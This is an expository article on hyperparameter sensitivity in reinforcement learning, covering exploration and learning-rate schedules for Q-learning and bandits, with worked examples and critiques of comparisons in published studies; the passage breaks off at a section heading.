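# Hyperparameter Sensitivity and Fair Comparison of Reinforcement-Learning Agents on Toy Environments

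## Learning agents, toy environments and the settings people tune

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Researchers have used the approach to play backgammon and Atari games and to control robots. Before learning starts, someone has to choose settings such as how often the program experiments and how far it shifts its estimates after each experience. These choices can determine whether the program learns anything useful, and they make it hard to tell which of two learning methods is better. Much of the work on this problem uses very small simulated tasks, where it is practical to try many settings and the researcher often knows the right answer in advance.

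### States, actions, rewards and the return

The learner, or agent, interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At each step it observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. For example, the environment might be a 4×4 grid with exits at the top left and bottom right. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. Every move earns a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the agent reaches an exit.

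The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. From the top right corner the nearest exit is three moves away, so the best possible return is −3 if γ = 1, and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 if γ = 0.9. An agent that moves at random from the same corner needs 22 moves on average. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, random or otherwise.

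Other designs put the reward at the goal. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, uses a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 before it. With γ = 0.99, a trip of 15 to 17 steps earns a discounted return of about 0.84 to 0.86. Only discounting makes a faster route score higher than a slower one, so with γ = 1 they would score the same.

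### One Q-learning update by hand

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

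The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that each update closes.

Suppose the agent stands in the second row, third column of the grid and moves left. Its current estimate for that move is −1.0, the reward is −1, and the best of the four estimates in the new cell is −1.2. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−1.2) = −2.08, so the gap is −1.08. A learning rate of α = 0.1 moves the estimate to −1.108, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to −1.54. The correct value is −2.71, since the starting cell is also three moves from an exit. The target differs from the correct value because it uses the new cell's estimate of −1.2, which is still wrong. Accurate values spread backwards from the exits over many visits. A small α slows this process, while a large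 α makes the estimates fluctuate more when rewards are noisy.

Besides the update, the agent needs a rule for choosing actions, usually ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action it currently rates best, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including that one. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the top-rated action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025.

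A bandit is the simplest task that shows why the random moves matter. It has a single state and several levers (the name comes from the slot machine), each giving a noisy reward around its own average. On a standard set of 2,000 random ten-lever bandits, with 1,000 pulls each, a learner with ε = 0 levels off at a reward of about 1 per pull, when the best possible is about 1.55. It finds the best lever in only about a third of the tasks. In the rest, unlucky early pulls make that lever look poor and the learner never goes back to it. With ε = 0.1 it usually finds the best lever, but can never pull it more than 91% of the time. With ε = 0.01 it learns more slowly, but would do best if the task went on long enough. The better value of ε therefore depends on how long the task lasts, and an obvious compromise is to start with a high ε and lower it over time.

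### Hyperparameters and schedules

The settings α and ε are hyperparameters: the experimenter fixes them before learning starts, and the algorithm does not learn them. The starting values in the table are also hyperparameters. If every lever of the bandit starts with an estimate of +5, far above any likely reward, even a learner with ε = 0 tries them all, because each disappointing reward lowers that lever's estimate below those of the untried levers. The discount factor γ is part of the environment when the task itself discounts rewards, but Patterson and colleagues count it as a hyperparameter when a researcher adds discounting inside the learner and scores the learner on the undiscounted sum of rewards. Learners built on neural networks can have dozens more hyperparameters.

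Q-learning as written above is an algorithm because it leaves these values open. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a table full of zeros, it becomes an agent that can be run. Patterson and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call the filled-in version a "fully-specified algorithm" and reserve "agent" for an individual learner. In their comparison with animal research, the open algorithm corresponds to a species of rat, the fully specified one to the laboratory subspecies, and the individual learner to a single rat in a maze. The distinction matters for claims of generality. "Q-learning solves these nine tasks" may mean that one agent solves all nine, or that someone found a different agent for each task, which is a much weaker claim.

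A hyperparameter can follow a schedule that changes it over time. Most schedules people use have one of four shapes. The values below are for ε, but the same shapes work for α.

| Schedule | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear, from 1 to 0.05 over 1,000 steps | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.905 | 0.525 | 0.05 |
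| Geometric, 0.995^t | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.606 | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| 1/t | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

By step 100 an agent on the 1/t schedule has almost stopped exploring, while one on the linear schedule still acts at random nine times in ten. The geometric schedule is very sensitive to its decay factor β. After 1,000 steps ε is 0.37 if β = 0.999 and 0.00004 if β = 0.99. Exploration also depends on whether t counts moves or whole episodes, which papers do not always make clear. Using a schedule therefore means choosing two or three numbers instead of one.

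*DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) compared several shapes of exploration schedule using DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table. One of them, 0.9999^t·|sin(t/2)|, swings between almost no exploration and a slowly falling ceiling. A schedule with inverse decay earned the highest average reward, ahead of a linear one that reached zero after 25,000 steps. But results differed substantially from run to run, and the paper concludes that the best choice is "highly task-dependent". The comparison also doesn't separate the shape of a schedule from its speed, so a linear schedule that reached zero sooner might have done better.

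*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) tested only linear schedules, lowering ε from 1.0 to 0.05 over 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of training. The differences in reward fell within the variation between repeated runs. The paper nonetheless suggests that longer exploration helps when the learner has 1,024 joint actions to choose from but makes no difference when it has 64. That is plausible, but the four schedules were probably too similar to show it, since halfway through training ε was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all of them.

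### Why researchers use toy environments

Bandits, gridworlds and three other small tasks recur throughout this literature. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and typically earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. In Mountain Car, the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed. The agent receives −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Cliffworld, or Cliff Walking, is a 4×12 grid with the start and the goal in the two bottom corners and a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step over the edge gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

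All of these are still in use. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests five methods, including Q-learning, on a small grid with walls. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) includes CartPole and Cliff Walking among its test tasks, and its description of each task points to reference hyperparameters in CleanRL, a public collection of implementations.

The most obvious reason to use toy environments is that they need little computation. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) measured this for DQN in *MDP Playground*. A complete run of 20,000 steps on one of their toy tasks took about 35 seconds on a single laptop core, while a run on an Atari game took 64 GB of memory and four CPU days, nearly ten thousand times as much computing time. Fifty toy runs, enough to try five settings with ten repeats each, take about half an hour.

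Small tasks also have known answers. Anyone can count the shortest route through a 4×4 grid, so it is easy to see when a learner has settled on a longer one. For Mountain Car, Patterson and colleagues note that an older method with hand-built features finds a good policy in a dozen or so episodes. That result gives a standard for judging DQN, which learns the task much more slowly and ends up with a worse policy.

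Toy tasks also let a researcher change one difficulty at a time. Rajan and colleagues generate random environments with eight states and eight actions, then delay the reward by a chosen number of steps, make it rarer, or add noise. An Atari game combines these difficulties. Some of what they learned carried over to larger tasks. In a toy task of moving an object to a target, performance depended strongly on how much simulated time passed between decisions. Tuning that interval in larger simulated robot tasks doubled scores in some cases compared with the default. The effect was weaker in the simpler tasks, so the toy result helped identify what to tune but was a poor guide to how much it would matter.

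Even a famous toy task can change while keeping its name. Mountain Car had continuous actions and a reward at the goal when it was introduced in 1990, but a later version had discrete actions and a reward of −1 per step. In 2016 the Gym software library began cutting off each episode after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues ran one neural-network learner with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The short cutoffs made the learner look better and more consistent because they hid the long episodes in which it got stuck.

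### Runs, seeds and two ways to keep score

A run is one complete training of an agent. Its seed determines the random numbers used for the network's starting weights, the exploratory moves and any chance events in the environment. A learning curve plots performance over time, either for one run or averaged over several. Patterson and colleagues recommend measuring time in steps rather than episodes. In their example, one learner spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode, while another stumbles on the goal after 100. Plotted by episode, the first may seem to learn much faster from the second episode on, though it has had a hundred times the experience.

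Identical settings can produce very different runs. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Mountain Car 1,000 times with the same hyperparameters. Most runs finished with a return near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so the average of about −425 describes few of them. On Puddle World, another small navigation task, about one run in twenty failed badly. An experimenter who does ten runs has roughly a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no failures.

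Researchers must also choose which rewards to count. Online performance is the reward an agent earns while it learns, including the effects of its exploratory mistakes. Test-phase performance is the reward the learned policy earns in a separate run after learning stops. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) measures test-phase performance by setting the learning rate to 0 and suppressing exploration.

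The two measures can rank the same learners in opposite order, as in the classic case of Cliffworld. Q-learning finds the shortest path, 13 moves along the edge of the cliff. With ε fixed at 0.1, each move beside the cliff carries a 2.5% chance of a random step over it, and about a quarter of attempted crossings end in a fall. Sarsa is a close relative whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, including exploratory moves, instead of the best one. It learns a longer route away from the edge and earns more during learning, but Q-learning's path is better in a test phase without exploration, with a return of −13. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both end up on the shortest path, so the difference depends on the exploration schedule.

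Tuning complicates every such comparison. Patterson and colleagues imagine a researcher who compares a new learner with a public copy of DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, but leaves DQN at default settings chosen for a different environment. The new learner looks far better. When the researcher retunes DQN for Lunar Lander, DQN improves greatly and the gap shrinks. Tuning both learners with equal care on every task would make the comparison fairer, but it also changes what the experiment measures. Each score then reflects both the algorithm and the search for its best settings on that task, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance. It remains an open question what someone can learn from a comparison of two tuned learners if they have a new task, cannot search for settings, and need a single agent that works as it is.

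## Decaying exploration rates in bandits and gridworlds

Constant exploration loses a lot of reward over a long task. Suppose a bandit has two levers that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.4, and otherwise nothing. With ε fixed at 0.1, half the random pulls land on the worse lever, so the agent pulls it at least 5% of the time and loses an average of at least 0.025 of reward per pull, or 2,500 over 100,000 pulls. A theorem for bandits describes how fast ε should fall to prevent this steady loss.

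### A schedule with a guarantee

The theorem concerns regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best lever. If lever j pays μ_j on average, the best lever pays μ*, and T_j(n) counts the pulls of lever j among the first n, then

regret after n pulls = μ*n − Σ μ_j E[T_j(n)]

With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to n. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method that does well on all such problems can make it grow more slowly than the logarithm of n. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that ε-greedy can achieve logarithmic growth if ε follows the rule

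ε_n = min{1, cK/(d²n)}

Here K is the number of levers, and the experimenter chooses c and d. The agent picks levers at random for the first cK/d² pulls, and after that ε falls as 1/n.

The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, each lever's average must stay fixed, and the experimenter must choose a d no larger than the gap between the best lever's average and the next best. Then, once n passes cK/d², the probability that the agent pulls any given inferior lever on pull n is at most c/(d²n), plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n if c is large enough (about 5 is enough). The printed theorem gives the threshold as cK/d, but the proof uses cK/d². Adding up the bound over the first n pulls gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows as the logarithm of n. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops the assumption of fixed averages, along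 with every other statistical assumption about the rewards, but that problem needs different methods.

Random pulls alone give each lever a number of samples that grows as (c/d²) ln n. The chance that two levers' sample averages come out in the wrong order shrinks exponentially with the number of samples times the square of the gap, so it falls as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to c × (gap/d)². If d is at most the gap, the exponent is large enough for logarithmic regret. If d is five times the gap, the exponent is 25 times smaller than when d equals the gap, and logarithmic regret is no longer guaranteed.

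This is awkward because the agent doesn't know the gap, or even which lever is best. Someone who knew the gap in advance would already know a good deal about the answer.

### Two levers, two gaps

With c = 5 and the two levers that pay with probability 0.9 and 0.4, the gap is 0.5, so d = 0.5 is allowed and cK/d² = 5 × 2/0.25 = 40. The agent makes 40 random pulls and then explores at a rate of 40/n, which is 0.4 at pull 100 and 0.04 at pull 1,000. The problem is harder if the levers pay with probability 0.55 and 0.45. The gap is then 0.1, and d = 0.1 gives 10/0.01 = 1,000 random pulls. ε is still 0.1 at pull 10,000.

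For each combination of schedule and problem, the table gives the expected reward lost during the fully random phase and the share of runs in which the worse lever has the higher average when that phase ends.

| Schedule | Levers at 0.9 and 0.4 | Levers at 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 (40 random pulls) | Loses 10; wrong in under 0.1% of runs | Loses 2; wrong in about 26% of runs |
| d = 0.1 (1,000 random pulls) | Loses 250; practically never wrong | Loses 50; wrong in under 0.1% of runs |

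On the hard problem, the 40-pull schedule leaves about a quarter of runs favouring the wrong lever. If the wrong lever stays ahead, the agent samples the better one only when it explores at random, which happens about 64 more times by pull 1,000 and 110 in total by pull 10,000. Most runs recover, because the average of a lever that pays 55% of the time rarely stays below 45% for long, but they recover too slowly to match the theorem. By a rough estimate, the chance of being on the wrong lever falls as n^(−0.4), so regret grows as a power of n rather than logarithmically.

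A small d is the cautious choice, but it lengthens the random phase. On the easy problem, the 1,000-pull schedule loses 25 times as much reward in its random phase as the 40-pull schedule does. A small d can be the worse choice even on the hard problem. If the game lasts only 1,000 pulls, the agent pulls at random throughout and loses 50. With the 40-pull schedule it would lose less, since it would favour the better lever more often than not. The logarithmic guarantee helps only in long games, and with c = 5 they may have to be very long.

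Small gaps make the random phase much longer, because its length grows with the inverse square of d. Cesa-Bianchi's slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give the example of a website choosing which banner to show each visitor. If two banners draw clicks from 2% and 1.5% of visitors, then d can be at most 0.005, and the rule with c = 5 picks banners at random for at least the first 400,000 visitors.

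### Well-tuned and badly tuned versions

Auer and colleagues also tested the rule on seven bandits, three with two levers and four with ten, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 pulls on each. The easiest had levers at 0.9 and 0.6, and the hardest had one lever at 0.55 and nine at 0.45. In every experiment they set d to the true gap, which a real learner wouldn't know.

No single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven bandits, so they searched roughly for the best c on each one. With this tuning, ε_n-greedy did better than its rivals almost everywhere. The main exceptions were the bandit with one lever at 0.55 and nine at 0.45, and another with levers at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The rule explores all levers equally often, so it wastes pulls on levers that earlier results could have ruled out.

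Performance fell quickly on six of the seven bandits as c moved away from its best value. When c was too small, regret grew linearly because the agent could settle on the wrong lever. When c was too large, regret still grew logarithmically, but much more steeply. The exception was a bandit with one lever at 0.9 and nine at 0.8, where a wide range of values worked. On that bandit, a wrong choice loses little reward, and all the wrong levers are equally bad.

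So the good results come from seven different agents, each with its own c and d. They show that the formula can describe a good schedule for most of these bandits. But a new bandit would require a new search, and in a real bandit that search would use up pulls.

### Why exploration should fade in a gridworld

In a gridworld the agent has to explore in many states, and the reason to decay exploration depends partly on the algorithm. Q-learning's estimates can converge to the correct values even if the agent moves at random forever, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably, but such an agent never acts on what it has learned. With Sarsa, constant exploration also changes the estimates, as it did in Cliffworld.

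Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave an example with three states. In one state, an agent that never explores would get a return of 75.8 from the better action and 74.9 from the other. If half of its moves are exploratory, the returns become 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action is now slightly better. An agent that always explores this much and learns with Sarsa will correctly learn to prefer the second action, but that action becomes the worse choice once exploration stops.

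To rule this out, they defined a class of exploration rules called GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". A rule belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1.

Under a GLIE exploration rule, Sarsa and Q-learning converge to optimal value estimates and optimal behaviour if the values are stored in a table, the learning rates are suitable and every state is reachable from every other.

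Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet, but a 1/n schedule meets both. Singh and colleagues set ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. With m actions, the chance of trying any particular one on the i-th visit is at least c/(mi). These chances add up to infinity, so the agent never stops trying the action, even though ε goes to zero. A constant ε fails the second condition because it never shrinks, while a geometric schedule fails the first because it shrinks too fast. With ε = 0.995^t, the expected total number of random moves is only 199, however long the agent runs.

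GLIE describes what happens in the limit, so it gives almost no help in choosing a schedule for a run of realistic length, and satisfying it does not make 1/t the better choice. In the first 1,000 steps, an agent on the 0.995^t schedule makes about 198 random moves, while one on the 1/t schedule makes seven or eight. The 1/t agent eventually makes more random moves in total, but only after about 10^86 steps.

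Decaying ε with the visit count n(s) is more useful in practice than decaying it with elapsed time. Suppose the agent first reaches a distant corner of the grid at step 1,000. A schedule based on elapsed time, such as 1/t, has already lowered ε to 0.001, so the agent will hardly explore that corner. If ε depends on visits to the state, it starts at its initial value there. This requires a counter for every state, which is easy in a gridworld but not when states are images or continuous measurements.

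Singh and colleagues point out that decaying exploration also causes the agent to gradually lose its ability to adapt. If someone moves the exit of a maze at step 10,000, an agent with ε = 0.0001 may keep taking the old route for a very long time. With constant exploration, the agent would detect the change but would never act optimally for long. The choice therefore depends on whether the task can change, which the agent usually cannot determine beforehand.

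### Two learners under three schedules

A schedule can also affect a comparison between algorithms. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary Q-learning with a new algorithm that chooses both an action and the number of steps to repeat it, here up to seven. The agent can then move down a long corridor with one decision instead of many, and information about a reward propagates back along the corridor faster.

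The experiments used three gridworlds of 6 × 10 cells, called Cliff, Bridge and ZigZag. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, falling off a cliff gives −1, and either ends the episode. All other moves give 0, and an episode that reaches neither ends after 100 steps. Each learner trained for 10,000 episodes with ε falling linearly from 1 to 0, falling logarithmically from 1 to 0.00001, or fixed at 0.1. The scores below are normalised areas under the reward curve, so a learner that reached the goal reliably from the start would score 1.

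| Schedule | Cliff, Q-learning | Cliff, TempoRL | Bridge, Q-learning | Bridge, TempoRL | ZigZag, Q-learning | ZigZag, TempoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Logarithmic | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

TempoRL never scores lower than Q-learning under any of the schedules, but the size of its advantage depends on the schedule. On ZigZag, the advantage is 0.35 with the linear schedule and 0.04 with the constant one. Changing Q-learning's schedule from linear to constant improves its score by 0.38, slightly more than replacing Q-learning with TempoRL and keeping the linear schedule.

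The paper's main result for these grids is that TempoRL reached a reward of 0.5 on Cliff 13.6 times faster than Q-learning, but both learners used the linear schedule, which is the worst of the three for Q-learning. With ε fixed at 0.1, both score 0.99 on Cliff, so such a lead probably matters little there. TempoRL still makes far fewer decisions under this constant schedule, about 5 compared with 17 for Q-learning.

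The constant schedule came out best even though theory recommends reducing ε over time. This may be because the scores appear to come from the test phase, so random moves during training don't directly lower them. Biedenkapp and colleagues conclude that the linear schedule explored too much and the logarithmic one too little, but the claim about the logarithmic schedule is doubtful. If "logarithmic" means that ε falls in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, as the final value of 0.00001 suggests, its average over the 10,000 episodes is about 0.09, almost the same as the constant schedule's. The difference in scores would then come from when the agent explores. Under the logarithmic schedule, it would move mostly at random in its early episodes and often fall off a cliff before finding the goal. By the time it had a good route to improve, it would have almost stopped exploring.

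TempoRL adds a hyperparameter, the maximum number of steps for which it can repeat an action, and the importance of this limit also depends on the exploration schedule. On ZigZag, varying the limit from 2 to 16 steps produced scores from 0.63 to 0.93 with the linear schedule, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 with the constant schedule. A researcher who tested TempoRL only with the constant schedule would conclude that the limit hardly matters.

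### How far the best schedule moves

The same sensitivity appears when a neural network replaces the table. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* tests all its exploration schedules on one task, CartPole. Among geometric schedules β^t, the best decay factor was 0.9999. With a larger β the agent acted at random too often, and with a smaller one it learned only early on and got stuck with a poor policy.

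The study's most interesting result is that which schedule looked best depended on the type of experience replay, in which DQN stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly. Basic replay picks stored moves at random, while prioritised replay favours those for which the network's estimate was furthest from its target. The inverse-decay schedule earned the highest reward with basic replay, nearly 300, but performed "dreadfully" with prioritised replay, while the linear, logarithmic and sinusoidal schedules each gained about 100. The runs were noisy, so some of this could be chance, but it is still a reason not to carry over a schedule from one version of an algorithm to another.

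The paper's results don't clearly support its suggestion that faster decay works better. The logarithmic rule, 1 − ln(t + 1)/10 if the logarithm is natural, lowers ε to 0.08 by step 10,000. The sinusoidal rule still averages about 0.23 at that point, yet it earned more reward. The names of schedules are also unreliable. This logarithmic rule reaches zero after about 22,000 steps, and its shape is quite different from that of the schedule with the same name in the gridworld experiment.

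An agent may need a new exploration schedule even if only its available moves change. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, studied agents that can use macroactions, fixed sequences of moves that an agent selects as if they were a single move. For each of four environments, including Cliff Walking and a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube, they made one version with the original moves and 31 with different sets of macroactions added. They report that the best ε schedule for Q-learning and DQN "can vary by orders of magnitude" between versions of the same environment.

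Cliff Walking shows how this can happen. The shortest path from start to finish takes 13 moves, and an agent choosing at random among the four possible moves has a 1 in 67 million chance of following it. One of the added macroactions carries out the entire path. An agent with this macroaction as a fifth option has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the solution on its first move, after which it has little reason to keep exploring. Other sets of macroactions make random play drift in particular directions, sometimes away from the goal. The amount of experience the agents needed varied by seven orders of magnitude across the versions of Cliff Walking. Li and colleagues mention the effect on schedules only in an appendix and give no figures for the best schedule in each version, so it is more an observation from running the experiments than a measured result.

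Researchers noticed the problem well before these studies. In *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Defazio and Graepel (2014) wrote that methods such as Sarsa need a falling ε for the best results, but that published work rarely used one because finding a schedule took a tedious search and was "extremely problem dependent". On the Atari game Seaquest, they found that a constant ε of 0.05 did well and even values above 0.2 produced a reasonable policy, while values below 0.02 did poorly. By contrast, MC-AIXI's designers chose a separate decay factor for each task on which they tested their general-purpose agent.

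### Restarting with longer runs

Several methods avoid choosing a schedule for each task, but all of them introduce settings of their own. One method, the doubling trick, is for schedules that depend on the length of the run. A linear schedule, for example, must specify when ε reaches its final value. The agent uses a schedule designed for 100 steps, then discards what it has learned and starts again with one designed for 200 steps, then 400, and so on.

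A bandit agent that knows it has N pulls can use about N^(2/3) of them to explore and then stay with the lever that has the best average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about N^(2/3), whatever the gap between the levers' mean rewards. An agent that doesn't know N can restart this procedure with runs that double in length. Each run's bound is then 0.63 times the next one's, so the total is at most 2.7 times the bound for the last run. Doubling increases regret by a larger factor when regret within each run is logarithmic. Each run then adds only a little more regret than the one before, so the total grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of pulls.

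The trick does not solve the problem of the unknown gap in the ε_n rule, which never required the length of the run. An experimenter could also halve d at each restart, so that it eventually falls below any gap. But halving d makes the random phase four times longer, so the runs would have to grow by more than a factor of four each time to keep the agent from spending more and more of its time pulling at random. The trick also adds three settings: the length of the first run, the growth factor, and whether the agent keeps any of its old estimates. Discarding them all matters little in a two-lever bandit but is a serious loss in a large maze.

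### Confidence bounds instead of random moves

Upper-confidence-bound methods, or UCB, do without ε altogether. The simplest version analysed by Auer and colleagues, UCB1, pulls each lever once and then always pulls the one with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n_j is the number of times the agent has pulled lever j. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 600 pulls, a lever with 500 of them has a bonus of 0.16 and a lever with 100 has a bonus of 0.36. The agent therefore returns to the less familiar lever unless its average is at least 0.20 lower. Exploration fades without a schedule because the bonus of a lever shrinks as the agent pulls it, and it concentrates on levers that could still turn out to be the best.

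UCB1 has logarithmic regret on any bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the gap to set it up. The gap still affects how much reward the agent loses. For two levers, the bound on regret after n pulls is about 8 ln n divided by the gap, so after 100,000 pulls it is about 190 for a gap of 0.5 and 920 for a gap of 0.1.

In the experiments on seven bandits, UCB1-TUNED usually did about as well as a well-tuned ε_n-greedy, though it has no parameter to tune. It estimates how variable each lever's rewards are and adjusts the bonus accordingly, but Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it. Another variant, UCB2, has one parameter. They set it to 0.001 on one bandit and kept that value for the others, where UCB2 did slightly worse than UCB1-TUNED. The comparison favored ε_n-greedy, which used the true gap and a separate parameter search on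 every bandit. UCB1-TUNED would probably be the better choice for a new bandit.

The method still relies on some knowledge of the task, because the 2 in the bonus is chosen for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards on another scale, the experimenter has to know their range or treat the size of the bonus as a hyperparameter. In Cliffworld, where a fall gives a reward of -100, a bonus below 1 would have little effect after the first fall.

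Gridworlds add a further difficulty because an action's value depends on what the agent does later, so an exploration bonus must also reflect uncertainty about later states. Yasui (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built six toy environments, each with a different obstacle to exploration, such as rare, misleading or very noisy rewards. Of the methods tested, only Linear Upper Confidence Least Squares, a confidence-bound method, found a near-optimal policy in all six. However, the thesis lists the best hyperparameters separately for each environment, so the result may show only that the algorithm can handle all six when tuned for each.

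### Letting results set the pace

Another approach keeps ε-greedy but ties ε to the agent's progress. *RBED* (Maroti, 2019) lowers ε only when the latest episode's reward reaches a threshold, and then raises the threshold. On the version of CartPole with a maximum score of 200, ε starts at 1 and the threshold at 0. Each success lowers ε by 1/195 and raises the threshold by 1, so the agent stops exploring after 195 successes. Slow and fast learners can therefore use the same rule, since each explores until its own results improve.

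Averaged over 20 runs, agents with this rule solved CartPole within 500 episodes far more often than agents with geometric decay. The geometric agents rarely succeeded, but they were faster when they did. Maroti doesn't give the decay factor for the geometric schedule or report a search for a better one, so a sensible rule may have been compared with a badly chosen baseline.

The rule also relies heavily on knowledge of CartPole. The experimenter has to choose a starting threshold, a target, the size of each increase and the size of each reduction in ε. The target of 195 comes from the official definition of solving the task. Maroti argues that such numbers are easier to choose than a decay factor because they describe the task and not the learner. That is true when the task has a known passing score, but on an unfamiliar task the experimenter may not know what a good score is. Luck can also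 trigger a reduction. In CartPole even random play keeps the pole up for about 20 steps, so roughly the first 20 reductions require no learning.

Li and colleagues used a similar rule to avoid choosing a schedule for each of their 32 action sets. They started ε at 1 and lowered it by 0.002 whenever the agent beat its best test reward so far by 0.002, down to a minimum of 0.1. If the reward rises gradually from 0 towards 1, ε is roughly equal to one minus the best result so far. Using test results instead of training episodes makes it less likely that ε falls because of a lucky result, but each test took 200 extra episodes in three of the four environments. Li and colleagues kept the rule's settings (the two step sizes, the minimum, and the number and frequency of tests) the same for all versions, as a fair comparison required.

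Error in the value estimates can also be used to adjust ε, in place of reward. In a simple version, each state has its own ε, which rises when updates to that state's estimates are large and falls when they are small. The agent then explores more where it still has something to learn, and may start exploring again if the environment changes. The experimenter has to decide what counts as a large update and how quickly ε should respond. What counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards and on the learning rate, and noisy rewards can keep updates large long after the agent has learned everything useful.

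A maze with a single reward at the exit causes trouble for both kinds of rule. If every estimate starts at zero, every update is also zero until the agent first reaches the exit. Zero updates also occur when an agent has finished learning, so a rule based on value error would stop exploration before the agent had found the reward. A rule based on reward would keep ε at 1, which is safer, but an agent moving at random may take an extremely long time to reach the exit of a large maze.

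## Learning-rate schedules in Q-learning, and a learner that sets its own

Researchers often lower both the exploration rate and the learning rate α over time, but for different reasons. They lower α because rewards and moves are noisy, and an agent that keeps making large updates never settles on accurate values. But if α shrinks too fast, the agent stops learning before its estimates are accurate.

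### Two conditions for convergence

The standard conditions on α are older than reinforcement learning. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level at which an unknown function reaches a given value when every measurement is noisy. An example is finding the dose of a drug to which half of all patients respond. The experimenter tries a dose, lowers it if the patient responds, raises it if not, and repeats this with smaller and smaller steps. Under some assumptions about the function and the noise, they proved that the dose approaches the right level if the step sizes meet two conditions. For learning rates, textbooks write them as

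α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … = ∞

α_1² + α_2² + α_3² + … < ∞

The first condition ensures that the agent can get from any starting estimate to the correct value. Suppose it is estimating the average reward of a single lever. The n-th update multiplies the remaining starting error by 1 − α_n, and the product of these factors goes to zero only if the rates add up to infinity. With α_n = 1/(n + 1)², the rates add up to about 0.64, and at least half of the starting error remains however many times the agent pulls the lever.

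The second condition limits noise. Each update adds α_n times the noise in the latest reward, which contributes variance proportional to α_n². If the squares have a finite sum, the noise still to come shrinks towards zero. A constant rate fails this condition. With α = 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 23% of that of a single reward. The condition is stricter than some problems require, although α still has to shrink towards zero. For a single lever, the estimate also converges with α_n = 1/√n, even though the squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

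The rate 1/n meets both conditions and makes the estimate equal the plain average of all rewards so far. The rate 1/n^ω also meets both conditions for any ω above 1/2 and up to 1. In Q-learning, n is the number of visits to a particular state-action pair, and the agent has to keep visiting every pair. The convergence results for GLIE exploration assume learning rates of this kind.

### When the environment changes

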